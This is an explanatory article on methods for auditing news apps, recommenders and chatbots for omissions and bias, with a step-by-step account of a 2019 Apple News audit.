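# Auditing News Curation Systems for Omissions and Bias

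## What is a news curation system, and what is an audit of one?

A news curation system, whether automated or staffed by editors, selects and orders news made by others. Examples include Apple News, Google News, the Facebook feed, chatbots that search the web, and email newsletters in which a journalist recommends other people's articles. An algorithm audit systematically tests a system from outside. The auditor gives it controlled inputs or collects its outputs, usually without access to its code. Some audits look for skew in what a system shows, while others try to establish what it leaves out, which is harder.

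Meta's block on news in Canada is a clear example of omission. By August 9, 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had removed Canadian and foreign news for users in Canada in response to the Online News Act, which requires large platforms to negotiate payment with Canadian news organisations. In November 2026, a local news site in Thunder Bay, Ontario, reported that Meta was still blocking news links in the country (Murray, 2026, *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains*). The block also applied to that article, so Thunder Bay readers could not have found a working link to it on Facebook that evening. Meta now expects news to return, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta says news 'very likely' to return to its platforms in Canada* (2026).

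Most Canadians did not notice the block. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, surveyed 1,463 adults almost a year into it for *Old News, New Reality* (2024). Only 22 percent knew about the block, and 70 percent of Facebook users said they still used the platform to read, watch, listen to or share news. Some news still got through, often as screenshots of articles. Awareness was still low two years later, at 41 percent of Facebook users and 26 percent of Instagram users, according to the Observatory's *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed* (2026).

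An experiment by Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, suggests why. They asked 1,261 people whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. A control group read arguments on both sides, and everyone else read only the arguments for one side plus one neutral fact. People with about half the information thought it was just as adequate as the control group thought theirs was, and they were slightly more confident in their decisions (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). In the control group 55 percent favoured merging, and reading only one side raised or lowered that share by roughly 33 percentage points, depending on the side. The dilemma was invented and the participants came from an online panel, so the figures do not apply directly to news readers.

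The Canadian case is unusually clear because news links are missing for every outlet and Meta has announced the reason. In most disputes about news apps, a critic can show that something is missing but needs separate evidence that the omission is systematic, and further evidence of its cause.

Journalism scholars use "gatekeeping" to mean reducing countless possible items to the few that reach an audience. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019), an audit of Apple News, treats such apps as gatekeepers. Agenda-setting is the claim that topics prominent in the news tend to become prominent in the public's mind. An auditor can observe gatekeeping by collecting what the app shows, but studying agenda-setting also requires evidence about the audience.

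An omission is also harder to detect than a wrong date or a loaded adjective, because it leaves nothing on the page to check or quote. To find one, an auditor has to compare the system's selections with a reference set, which is a list of the stories or outlets it could have selected. A single omission proves little. Apple's editors consider 100 to 200 pitches a day for a list that shows five stories at a time, so they reject most of them. An audit should therefore test for systematic omission, in which a kind of story, source, place or viewpoint is missing more often than one would expect from the reference set.

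### Five kinds of system

Editors still choose some of the most prominent lists by hand, including the five Top Stories in Apple News. Newsletter writers do similar work, often alone. *Understanding Journalists' Workflows in News Curation* (Atreja, Srinath and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten journalists who compile newsletters from many publishers. They chose stories based on experience and a sense of their readers, but they also used algorithms to find candidates. A hand-picked list can therefore omit stories because an algorithm left them out of the candidates.

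Popularity-ranked lists order stories by some sign of attention, such as clicks or shares. Bandy and Diakopoulos place the Trending Stories section of Apple News in this group. An algorithm fills that section, which sits just below the editors' list. If a list turns over too quickly, a good story may not have time to rise.

Personalised recommenders and news search score candidate stories for a particular user or query. The European Union's Digital Services Act defines both as fully or partly automated systems that a platform uses to suggest information or set its order, including in answer to a search. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) adopts this definition. According to Atreja and colleagues, Google News, for example, crawls more than 20,000 publishers, applies eligibility rules, and ranks what remains by prominence, authoritativeness and freshness. Prominence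 depends on how many outlets cover a story and how high they place it on their own sites, so a story that only one small outlet has will score poorly on it, whatever its merits.

AI assistants are chatbots that answer questions, often by searching the web and citing what they find. When they search, a search step selects which pages to fetch, and the model then selects which of those to use and cite. The user gets a few paragraphs with a handful of links rather than a ranked list to scroll down.

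News discovery tools work inside newsrooms, before publication. They rank documents or events as possible stories, typically by a number called a newsworthiness score. Algorithm Tips, for example, helps journalists find leads about the algorithms that US government bodies use. Readers see the resulting stories but not the ranking.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The audit began as a way to detect racial discrimination by landlords and estate agents. When a black home-seeker complained of a refusal, American fair housing groups sent a comparable white person to ask about the same house or apartment. If the agent offered it to the white person, the group had evidence it could take to court. Yinger's *Closed Doors, Opportunities Lost* dates the first small American research studies of this kind to 1955 and 1971, and a large British one to 1967. In 1977 the US Department of Housing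 and Urban Development sponsored a national study with 3,264 audits in 40 metropolitan areas, which found significant discrimination in both sales and rentals.

Much of the skill was in making the two testers alike. For a second national study, in 1989, researchers matched testers by sex, age and general appearance, assigned them similar finances and families, and gave them the same training. The two visited soon after each other, in random order. The researchers always assigned the minority tester a slightly higher income, so that a lower income could not explain worse treatment.

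The researchers in that study drew their homes from newspaper advertisements, so the results covered only advertised homes. Yinger points out that many owners sell by word of mouth precisely to avoid certain buyers. Audits of news have the same limit, because an audit can detect exclusion only within the list it starts from.

Researchers studying hiring replaced the testers with fictitious résumés. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with such résumés, giving each a white-sounding or an African American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, explains that researchers use audits instead of asking employers directly because surveys and interviews on such subjects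 encourage socially acceptable answers.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed testing internet platforms in a similar way. They opened with the example of SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines ran for travel agents. Employees had learned that users tended to choose the first flight on the screen, so the company put its own flights first, often when they were longer and more expensive. In 1984 US regulators gave anyone the right to see the ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that disclosure would settle as much today. Reddit had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that code did.

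The audit method changed when researchers applied it to platforms. Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, but an algorithm audit usually targets one company, which may resist it. An algorithm audit also needs many trials, because a recommendation can appear on one person's screen for any number of reasons. Sandvig and colleagues set out five audit designs. The table lists these designs by their common names, with limits drawn from Sandvig and colleagues' paper and from Meßmer and Degeling.

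| Type | What the auditor does | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reads the code, and sometimes the model and its training data | The written rules, and faults in how the system takes in data | How the rules behave with live data and real users |
| User survey | Asks users what the system shows them | Users' experiences and suspicions | Causes, and whatever users forget or never noticed |
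| Scraping | Runs a script that requests pages or results repeatedly and saves them | Public output, in bulk and over time | Output tailored to individual accounts |
| Sock puppet | Runs software that poses as users who differ in chosen ways | Whether a change of location or viewing history changes the output | Whether real people with long histories get the same results |
| Crowdsourced | Has many real people collect what their own devices show them | Output on real devices and accounts | People who did not take part, and the full history behind each screen |

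The survey is the weakest of the five methods for detecting omissions. A year after Meta removed news from Facebook in Canada, most Facebook users there told pollsters that they used the platform for news. Saved output is much better evidence, but somebody has to save it in time. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), an overview of the field, warns that algorithmically curated content is short-lived.

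Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly because they expected US computer-crime law to make scraping and sock puppets too risky. They were too pessimistic, since by 2022 one team had trained 100,000 sock puppets on YouTube, though most platforms' terms of service still forbade the practice.

The meaning of "crowdsourced" has also broadened. In the 2014 paper, it referred to recruits who carry out assigned searches, whereas Meßmer and Degeling include people who donate records of their ordinary use. Assigned searches let the auditor vary one thing at a time. Donated records are closer to real life but make it much harder to tell why two people saw different things.

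The meaning of "audit" has broadened even more. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that the term now covers almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies that only record outputs and manipulate nothing. An audit that found bias in an app may therefore not have involved an experiment. Informal kinds include user-engaged audits, in which ordinary users help find, interpret or report a system's faults, and ad hoc audits, which are checks people make during normal use without a sampling plan or written protocol.

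### Where a story can go missing

Résumé tests cover only what Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice" of hiring. They cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in employment, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the callback and missed substantial discrimination that came afterwards. An audit of a news app can miss as much, because a story can drop out at four points on its way to a reader.

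A story may be missing from a news app because no outlet published it. Perhaps no reporter went to the council meeting, or a news discovery tool ranked the key document so low that nobody opened it. An auditor who compares the app with the published news won't detect the omission, because the story is missing from both.

A published story may still never become available to the system. Apple's editors feature only articles in Apple News Format, so a publisher that supplies a plain feed can appear elsewhere in the app but not in Top Stories. The Canadian block also operates at this stage. News outlets cannot post to Canadian users at all, so Facebook has none of their posts to rank.

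The next stage is selection itself, where the system has the story but an editor or a ranking formula doesn't select it. People who accuse an app of bias usually mean this stage, and an auditor can isolate it only after ruling out the two before it. Suppose a small newspaper never appears in Top Stories. The editors may dislike its politics or think its work is weak, or the paper may never have adopted the format. The count is zero in each case, but the remedies differ, and in the last case the paper is partly responsible for the remedy.

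Finally, the system may select a story that the reader does not see. The story may sit too far down the list, or be replaced before the reader opens the app. At the time of the 2019 audit, the Apple News widget on the iPhone showed only the first two Top Stories and the first two Trending Stories. Bandy and Diakopoulos argue that an audit should examine consumption as well as a system's mechanism and content, but they had to leave consumption out because Apple tightly restricts data on what people do inside the app. In another study, Diakopoulos and Daniel Trielli had been able to examine consumption for Google, using referral records for 2,639 articles to measure how much extra traffic each position in the Top Stories box brought.

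## How can an auditor measure what was left out?

An auditor can save a system's output but has to build the reference set, and two reasonable reference sets can give opposite results for the same output.

Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes the difficulty of finding out what journalists ignored as the problem of the "unobserved population". Tim Groeling, a political scientist, got around it by studying whether television networks aired the results of presidential approval polls. Poll results exist whether or not a network airs them, so a researcher can count the ones that never aired.

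### Choosing a reference set

The obvious baseline for measuring omissions is everything that outlets published that day. Archives such as Media Cloud and GDELT collect online news in bulk, but *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) points out that they over-represent outlets without paywalls, because those outlets' articles are easier to copy. Compared with such an archive, an app that showed free and paywalled outlets in their true proportions would seem to neglect the free ones. The archives also give a story buried deep in a website the same weight as the lead story on the homepage.

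The system's own index, which is everything it could have selected, is a better reference set for judging selection alone, but outsiders can rarely see it. Access to the index might help settle a dispute that Bandy and Diakopoulos mention, over whether Google gives more exposure to sources with left-leaning audiences partly because the web holds more of their content.

A rival system's output is easy to collect and covers the same day's news, but both systems may omit the same stories. Editors' choices reflect news judgement, but comparing them with an algorithm's choices can only show that the two lists differ. In the Apple News audit, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's name appeared 12 times in the headlines chosen by the algorithm and never in those chosen by editors, but we can't determine from this comparison which list was wrong.

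Researchers who study protests have long measured omissions by comparing news coverage with a list of known events. McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, in *Images of protest*, compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in two newspapers and on three television networks. Police records have gaps too, since a permit file will not include a march held without an application. Myers and Caniglia (2004), in *All the Rioting That's Fit to Print*, used newspapers across the United States to list the civil disorders of 1968 and 1969. The New York Times and the Washington Post together had covered fewer than half of them, and their choices depended on the intensity of the event, its distance and the size of the city, among other things. This list would also miss any riot that no newspaper reported.

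How much an outlet seems to omit depends on what its coverage is compared with. Using a large set of protests in China gathered from posts on the social network Weibo, Zhang found that government accounts on Weibo covered 0.4 percent of the protests and news media accounts covered 6.3 percent. The news media look forthcoming compared with the government accounts because they covered about 16 times as many protests, but they still missed nearly 94 percent of the protests in the set.

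### Omission rates and selection ratios

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose outlets publish 1,000 stories in a day, 600 of them local and 400 national, and an app shows 100 of these, 20 local and 80 national. The omission rate for a group is the share of its stories in the reference set that the system did not show:

omission rate of group g = 1 − s(g) / N(g)

Here s(g) is the number of the group's stories that the system showed, and N(g) is the number in the reference set. The omission rate is 97 percent for local stories and 80 percent for national ones. Both are high because the app has room for only a tenth of the day's news, so a high omission rate is not by itself evidence of bias.

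The selection ratio compares the two groups' chances of appearing:

selection ratio of a to b = [s(a) / N(a)] / [s(b) / N(b)]

A ratio of 1 means equal chances. In the example the ratio is (20/600) / (80/400), or about 0.17, so a local story was one sixth as likely to be selected as a national one. Auditors should divide the selection rates, because dividing the omission rates gives 1.2, which makes the same gap look trivial.

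Suppose the app had access to only 100 of the local stories, because most local papers never supplied theirs, and to all 400 national ones. The selection ratio against the app's index is (20/100) / (80/400), which is 1. Compared with a rival app that showed only 10 local stories in 100, this app would even appear to favor local news. All three comparisons are correct, and together they suggest that local stories go missing before selection. An auditor with only one reference set would not have discovered this.

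### Concentration and evenness

Many auditors have no reference set, only the output. They can still describe how the output divides among outlets, and the simplest measure is the top-k source share, the fraction of all selected stories that comes from the k most-shown outlets:

top-k share = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / n

Here n is the total number of stories, and the outlets are in order from most-shown to least.

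Shannon equitability uses every outlet's share instead of only the largest. If pᵢ is outlet i's share of the stories and S is the number of outlets, then:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and equitability = H / ln S

The Shannon diversity index, H, reaches its maximum of ln S when all S outlets have equal shares. Dividing H by ln S gives a score from 0, when one outlet has everything, to 1, when all shares are equal.

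The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, runs the other way, with 0 for perfect equality. It adds up the differences between every pair of outlets, counting each pair in both directions, and scales the total:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |nᵢ − nⱼ| / (2 × S × n)

If four outlets have 70, 10, 10 and 10 stories, H is 0.940 and ln 4 is 1.386, so equitability is about 0.68. Adding a fifth outlet with no stories to the reference set doesn't change H, because that outlet adds nothing to the sum, but the divisor becomes ln 5, or 1.609.

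| Measure | Four outlets that appeared | Fifth outlet added, with no stories |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 source share | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Shannon equitability | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Gini index | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The app's output is identical in both columns, so an auditor who computes these indices only from the outlets that appeared cannot detect that an outlet was left out entirely. The top-k share is the same even when the auditor knows about the fifth outlet.

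With this correction, an auditor could make almost any system look uneven by adding obscure outlets to the reference set. If the set held 100 outlets and 96 of them got nothing, the same output would have an equitability of only 0.20. Bandy and Diakopoulos describe their divisor as the maximum possible index "for the population", and readers of any such audit need to know which outlets belong to that population. The indices also don't measure which outlets get the most stories. If the 70 stories went to a different one of the four outlets, with the opposite politics, none of the values would change.

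The overlap coefficient compares two lists, A and B, directly:

overlap = (number of items in both lists) / (number of items in the shorter list)

Bandy and Diakopoulos chose the overlap coefficient to test for personalisation because some phones showed four trending stories while larger devices showed six. If all four stories on the small screen are also among the six, the coefficient is 1, correctly indicating that the phone's owner got nothing unusual. But it is unsuitable for measuring omission, because it stays at 1 even though the small screen lacks two of the six stories, an omission rate of 33 percent.

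### Zero counts and unequal samples

Finding no stories from an outlet is stronger evidence of exclusion when the auditor has collected more stories. Suppose an outlet supplies a share p of what a system selects in the long run, and each selection is independent of the others. The chance of seeing none of its stories in a sample of n is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the outlet's true share is below about 3/n.

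The fifth outlet had no stories out of 100, so the bound is about 3 percent. Its true share could still be 2 percent, which may be all that a small outlet would get from a fair system. An outlet with a 2 percent share would be absent from 13 percent of samples this size by chance.

The assumption of independence often fails for news. Stories in the Apple News editors' list stayed up about seven hours on average, so an auditor who saved that list every hour would record each story about seven times. Three hundred records would contain only about 43 different stories, and the bound would be 7 percent instead of 1 percent. Removing the duplicates only partly solves the problem, since one huge event can fill a whole day's list with stories from the few outlets that cover it best.

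Sample size also affects counts of distinct outlets, because a longer collection gives rare outlets more chances to turn up. Rarefaction, a technique from ecology, corrects for this. The auditor calculates how many outlets the larger sample would be expected to contain if it were cut down at random to m stories, the size of the smaller one:

expected outlets = Σᵢ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, m) / C(n, m)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so each term is the chance that outlet i appears at least once. A random draw of 10 stories from the sample of 70, 10, 10 and 10 would include about three outlets on average instead of four. The Apple News audit found 83 outlets in the algorithm's list and 87 in the editors' list, but the algorithm's figure comes from about two and a half times as many stories. At equal sample sizes, the editors' lead would probably be wider.

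### Outlets, events, viewpoints and facts

Besides omitting outlets or stories, a system can show every outlet but leave out an event, or cover the event but leave out one side's view of it. *You Are What You Read* (2026), which introduces a dataset of Hindi political news, gives examples that distinguish the last two cases. In one, a reporter covers a single party's rally and leaves out nothing important about it, so any bias lies in the choice of event. In the other, a reporter picks a newsworthy event but withholds the incumbent's response and record.

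*Unraveling Media Perspectives* (2025) draws a similar line between selecting events and omitting facts or perspectives within them. The line isn't always clear. Haider and colleagues give the example of a gloomy story about the economy that stresses inflation and ignores rising wages, which could count as slanted presentation of one topic or as selection among facts. An auditor needs different reference sets to find missing events and missing facts, because a list of outlets won't reveal a missing fact and the full text of an article won't reveal a missing event.

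### The Media Bias Detector

The Media Bias Detector, a public tool built mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, measures selection across major news publishers. *MEDIA BIAS DETECTOR* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) starts from the statistical meaning of bias, a systematic difference from a true value. News has no agreed true value, so the researchers compare publishers with one another and each publisher with its own past.

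The tool saves each publisher's homepage five times a day. It ranks the articles by their distance from the top of the page, the size of the headline and the accompanying images, and analyses the 20 most prominent. A language model assigns each of these articles to one of 33 topics. The tool covered 10 publishers at first and 21 by 2026.

The tool also builds its own list of events. Software converts each article into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, links articles whose numbers are very similar, and keeps any linked group of at least three articles. A language model then adds articles the software missed and removes those that don't belong. Within each event, the tool groups similar factual sentences from different publishers, so a researcher can see which publishers left out a widely reported fact.

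In a test on October 1, 2024, the day of the US vice-presidential debate, human annotators agreed closely with the tool about which articles belonged to which event. But the tool assigned only 361 of that day's 791 articles to one of the 22 events it identified. It does not list events that only one or two articles covered, so it will not record that the other publishers omitted them. It also cannot find events that every publisher ignored. The method works best for stories that some major publishers covered heavily and others skipped.

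The tool found its largest imbalance within election coverage. Among more than 140,000 articles from 2024, Haider and colleagues counted over four times as many about the presidential horse race (polls and strategy) as about all policy topics combined. They don't say what the right proportion would have been, and they decline to give any publisher a bias score. I think that restraint is correct for a general-purpose tool, but a critic who wants to prove that policy was neglected still has to defend a standard for how much coverage it should have received.

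### What language models leave out of summaries

When a language model summarises several articles, the auditor has to decide what a fair mix of viewpoints would be. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 open models on groups of articles about the same event, with left, centre and right outlets in every group. They scored the summaries against two standards: equal space for each leaning, and the same proportions as the input. If six of ten articles come from the left and two each from the centre and right, a summary with those proportions fully meets the second standard but misses the first, because the left gets 40 percentage points more space than either of the others.

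The models consistently gave too little space to centrist perspectives and too much to partisan ones. That result depends on a classifier that labels text as left, centre or right. It also depends on ratings of publishers' political leanings from the company AllSides, because the researchers applied each outlet's rating to all its articles. The classifier may have labelled some centrist text as partisan, which would exaggerate the shortage of centrist perspectives.

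Huang and colleagues also measured how many of the people, organisations and places named in the articles also appeared in the summary. Fewer did when the models were instructed to be fair, and this was true of all three model families. An auditor who checked only the political balance would have missed this loss.

Accuracy tests are even less suited to finding omissions. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries from the tools built into Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. On average, the original article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences. This score covers only the sentences in the summary, so a summary with a single correct sentence would score 100 percent however much it left out. The summaries toned down 41 percent of articles favourable to Republicans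 but only 23 percent of those hostile to them. Either leaving out praise or using milder wording could produce that pattern, and the score for political stance does not distinguish the two.

To calculate an omission rate, an auditor has to take the denominator from the source material. *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of hospital records, separately judges whether a source sentence belongs in the summary and whether its content appears there. A sentence that belongs but whose content is missing counts as an omission. To estimate what belongs, the researchers trained a model on summaries written by clinicians. A news version could learn from editors in the same way, but it would also reproduce their habits.

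In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) try to check the second judgement without searching the summary for the fact. They alter one fact in the source, for example changing "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and measure how far this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The drop should be larger if the summary contains the fact. On 80 matched pairs of summaries from a meeting dataset, the method ranked the summary with the omission as more suspect about 76 to 83 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50 percent. When the researchers subtracted the effect of rewording the fact, the figure fell to 59 to 62 percent, so much of the signal came from wording. A person also still has to choose which facts to test.

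Not every missing fact matters, and a headline has to leave out nearly everything. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) uses a more forgiving standard for previews with a headline and an image. A language model writes down what a reader would infer from the preview, then what a reader would understand from the full article, and the test flags an omission when the two differ. This comes closer to measuring the harm people worry about, but the reader is simulated.

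*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than the middle or end. Average similarity was 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle and end. Reporters usually put the most important facts first, so in news some of this difference may reflect good summarising.

### What chatbots leave out of answers

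A chatbot's answer to an open question has no single source text to compare it with, so Noels, Bied and colleagues used other chatbots as the reference in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025). They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures, and counted an omission when a model did not mention a crime or achievement that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. The models agreed on at least one alleged crime for 310 figures from one group of developed countries, and GPT-4o left out such an allegation for 9 percent of those figures.

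Agreement among models is a weak substitute for the truth because it cannot reveal something that nearly all of them leave out. Most models on the panel were Western, so Noels and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated omissions by the non-Western ones. The models agreed on an alleged crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, too few to support firm conclusions about the country where censorship is the most obvious concern. Answer length also matters, since three of the models that omitted most, Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, gave shorter answers on average.

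*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) used a model's own reasoning as the reference set. DeepSeek's reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so the researchers looked for material that appeared in the working but not in the answer. The differences were most prominent for politically sensitive prompts, particularly those that mentioned the Chinese government or used language about mobilising people. Any writer drops some material between notes and final draft, so the clustering of losses around particular subjects is more telling than the losses themselves. The method cannot detect the omission of facts that the model never wrote in its working.

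## How is a news app audited, step by step?

In January 2019 Apple News had 85 million active users, and on some days its Top Stories list brought Vox.com more than half of that site's traffic. *Apple News is excluding local newsrooms from its coveted traffic bump* (2019), Nicholas Diakopoulos's article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports these figures and describes an audit of the app that he and Jack Bandy had just run at Northwestern University. The full study, published in 2020, is a good model for other auditors because the researchers tested their main assumptions before relying on them. It describes the app as it was in 2019, and Apple has since changed it.

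Bandy and Diakopoulos divide an audit into three parts. Mechanism covers whether people or software pick the stories, how often the list changes, and whether it adapts to the reader or the reader's location. Content covers which outlets and topics the system shows. Consumption covers what readers then pay attention to.

An auditor first finds out how the app chooses stories, because this determines how much data to collect. If everyone gets the same list, a script that repeatedly saves one phone's screen will capture the app's whole output. If the list depends on reading history, the same script records only what one artificial reader with no history would get, so the auditor needs many real users instead.

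### Getting the lists out of the app

Apple News has no public interface through which a program can request its stories. In an October 2018 pilot study, reported in *Getting to the Core of Algorithmic News Aggregators*, Bandy and Diakopoulos looked for a hidden interface by inspecting the traffic between the app and Apple's servers, but Apple had locked it with a security certificate that only the app holds. They then used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered workers between 75 cents and two dollars for a screenshot of Trending Stories, the list that an algorithm fills.

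Screenshots need a lot of processing. Software could read the headlines but not the outlets' names, which the app displayed as logos, so the researchers searched the web for each headline to find out who had published it. Over 72 hours they received 116 usable screenshots, but none for 23 of those hours.

For the main audit, the researchers ran the app on simulated phones, which are programs that imitate an iPhone on a computer. A script could open the app and record its lists day and night. The researchers used paid workers only for the one test that required real people's phones.

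### Timing the updates

The researchers first had a script check Trending Stories every two minutes for 24 hours. The list updated every 20 minutes on average, so they decided to save it every five minutes in later data collection. They would miss a story only if it appeared and disappeared between two checks, which would be unusual because the average trending story stayed up for 2.9 hours.

In the pilot, the researchers had estimated a much longer refresh interval of about 60 minutes. Without a script to watch the list, they had asked each worker for three screenshots at equal intervals. If all three showed different headlines, the list must have changed at least twice between the first and the last, so the refresh interval had to be shorter than that span. They started with a span of 90 minutes and cut it by ten minutes each time a worker caught two changes. At 70 minutes, none of the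 first five workers caught two changes, but some of the 15 recruited next did. At 60 minutes, none of 20 workers did, and the researchers stopped.

Twenty workers is a small sample, but chance alone does not explain the gap between the two figures. If updates had come at random moments averaging 20 minutes apart, about 60 percent of those workers should have caught a double change. Either Apple began updating the list more often between October 2018 and the main audit, or many of the screenshots were out of date. A worker who forgot to reload the app would have captured the old list again, making the section seem to update less often than it did.

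### Fifty state capitals and a control phone

The researchers next tested whether location affected Trending Stories. They simulated phones in the 50 state capitals and compared the stories on each with those on a control phone. Like the second tester in a housing audit, the control phone matched the phone under test in everything but the trait being tested, which here was location.

An auditor can also use a control phone to tell whether a difference comes from location or timing. Suppose a phone set to Boise shows a story that a phone set to Albany did not show ten minutes earlier. The app might be showing it because of the phone's location or because the story is new. If the story is new, it will also appear on the control phone.

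The researchers found no adaptation to location, so readers in Oregon and Florida got the same trending stories and missed the same ones. But the test used simulated phones, which have no owners or reading habits, so it could not show whether the app adapted to individuals.

### Screenshots on the hour

To test for personalisation, the researchers paid workers in different places to take a screenshot of Trending Stories on the hour. They got 83 usable screenshots and used the overlap coefficient to compare them with the lists their automated phone had saved.

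The mean overlap was 0.97, so a few workers had stories that the automated phone did not. When the researchers also counted stories from the automated phone's previous list as matches, the mean rose to 1.00. Almost all the apparent differences between people arose because some phones were one update behind.

By a rough calculation, a short delay could account for the remaining differences. If the list updates every 20 minutes and reaches some phones two and a half minutes late, about one screenshot in eight would show the previous list. If each of those had one outdated story among its four, the mean overlap would be 0.97. Diakopoulos, writing in CJR, also attributed the differences to a possible delay of a few minutes while Apple's servers update.

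Accepting matches from the preceding list added only a story or so to the comparison, because the average story stayed up through eight or nine updates and consecutive lists were nearly the same. This gave personalised stories little extra chance of passing as ordinary ones. The size of the sample is a bigger weakness. Even if all 83 screenshots came from different people and none had an unexplained story, the 3/n rule only shows that fewer than about 4 percent of users were getting something different. Bandy and Diakopoulos therefore report "minimal" personalisation. The one known exception was that users could block outlets they did not want to see.

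### Why the pilot seemed to find personalisation

In the pilot, the researchers had reported the opposite, that the list did adapt to individual users. They ran three tests, asking workers to take a screenshot at the same minute:

| Time of test (Pacific) | Usable screenshots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 19, 1:00 pm | 10 | All showed the same headlines |
| October 31, 6:05 am | 13 | 12 matched; one had two different stories |
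| October 31, 7:35 am | 10 | 7 matched; there were three versions in all |

In the last test, two workers in the same zip code saw different headlines. The researchers inferred that location could not explain the difference and that the app was probably personalising the list.

That inference would hold only if the screenshots showed the same moment. The rule was to compare every pair of screenshots and report adaptation if any pair differed, so one outdated phone was enough to produce that result. Bandy and Diakopoulos acknowledged that screenshots from the same minute could be almost 60 seconds apart, and that a worker who had not reloaded the app might have captured older stories. They added that a user who had blocked CNN, for example, would see a different list even without any personalisation by Apple.

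The 60-second spread is the least likely of these explanations. Even if the list updated every 20 minutes, only about one test in 20 would straddle an update, but differences appeared in two tests out of three. Outdated lists and slow delivery could have affected many more phones. The unexpected headlines may have come from the previous list, but this can't be checked now because the researchers have no record of what the list showed just before each test. The pilot had no control phone, and their longer collection of screenshots had ended several days before October 31.

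The pilot's result therefore should not count as evidence that Apple once personalised Trending Stories and later stopped. The method certainly changed after the pilot, because the researchers then had a continuous record from a control phone and could look up where an unexpected headline had come from.

### Two months of headlines

After establishing that one phone could represent nearly all users, the researchers ran a script for 62 days, from March 9 to May 9, 2019, to save both Trending Stories and Top Stories. The table combines figures from the study and from Diakopoulos's article.

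| Measure | Trending Stories (algorithm) | Top Stories (editors) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 3,144 | 1,268 |
| Outlets that appeared | 83 | 87 |
| Share of the top three outlets | 45.2% | 23.7% |
| Share of the top ten outlets | 74.8% | 55.7% |
| Shannon equitability | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| Share of local and regional outlets | 0% | 8.3% |
| Average time between turnovers | 2.9 hours | 7.2 hours |

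The editors spread their choices more widely on every measure of concentration. The equitability scores correspond to a list split equally among 21 outlets for Trending Stories and 33 for Top Stories.

These scores exclude any outlet with no stories in the list. The two lists shared only 40 outlets, and 130 outlets appeared in at least one of them. If an auditor uses all 130 as the reference set for both lists, equitability falls to about 0.63 for the algorithm and 0.72 for the editors. The gap stays about the same, so the editors' advantage does not depend on which of these reference sets the auditor uses.

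The algorithm favoured CNN, Fox News and the celebrity magazine People. The editors relied most on the Washington Post and CNN, and used Fox News far less. Only CNN and the Post were among the ten most-shown outlets for both the algorithm and the editors.

Local journalism was scarce in both the trending stories and the editors' picks. None of the 3,144 trending stories came from a local or regional outlet, and chance is an implausible explanation in a sample that large. The editors picked stories from 20 such outlets, but half of those stories came from the Los Angeles Times. The other 19 outlets together had roughly 50 stories over two months, less than one a day.

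The pilot, with only three days of data, had found a local newspaper, The State of South Carolina, in Trending Stories. The algorithm may have changed, or the pilot may have misidentified the source. It identified outlets by searching the web for each story's headline, and a local paper's website often carries national stories under their original headlines.

The researchers also looked for topics that appeared in the headlines of one list and not the other. Only the editors' headlines had phrases such as "affordable care act", "measles cases", "sanctuary cities" and "new zealand mosque". The algorithm's headlines were more often about celebrities, the Trump family and shocking events, and at least 11 of them included "florida man". This supports the researchers' conclusion that the algorithm showed more soft news and the editors more policy and international news. It is weaker evidence that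 a list left out a particular event. Trending Stories could lack the phrase "new zealand mosque" and still include the attack, under a headline that used "Christchurch" instead.

### Readers and candidate stories

The researchers didn't have Apple's data on what people read, so they could only count stories. When they calculated each source's share, they counted every story once, whether it led the list all day or sat at the bottom for half an hour. A script that checks the app every five minutes could weight stories by position and time on screen, but it would still measure only exposure, not reading.

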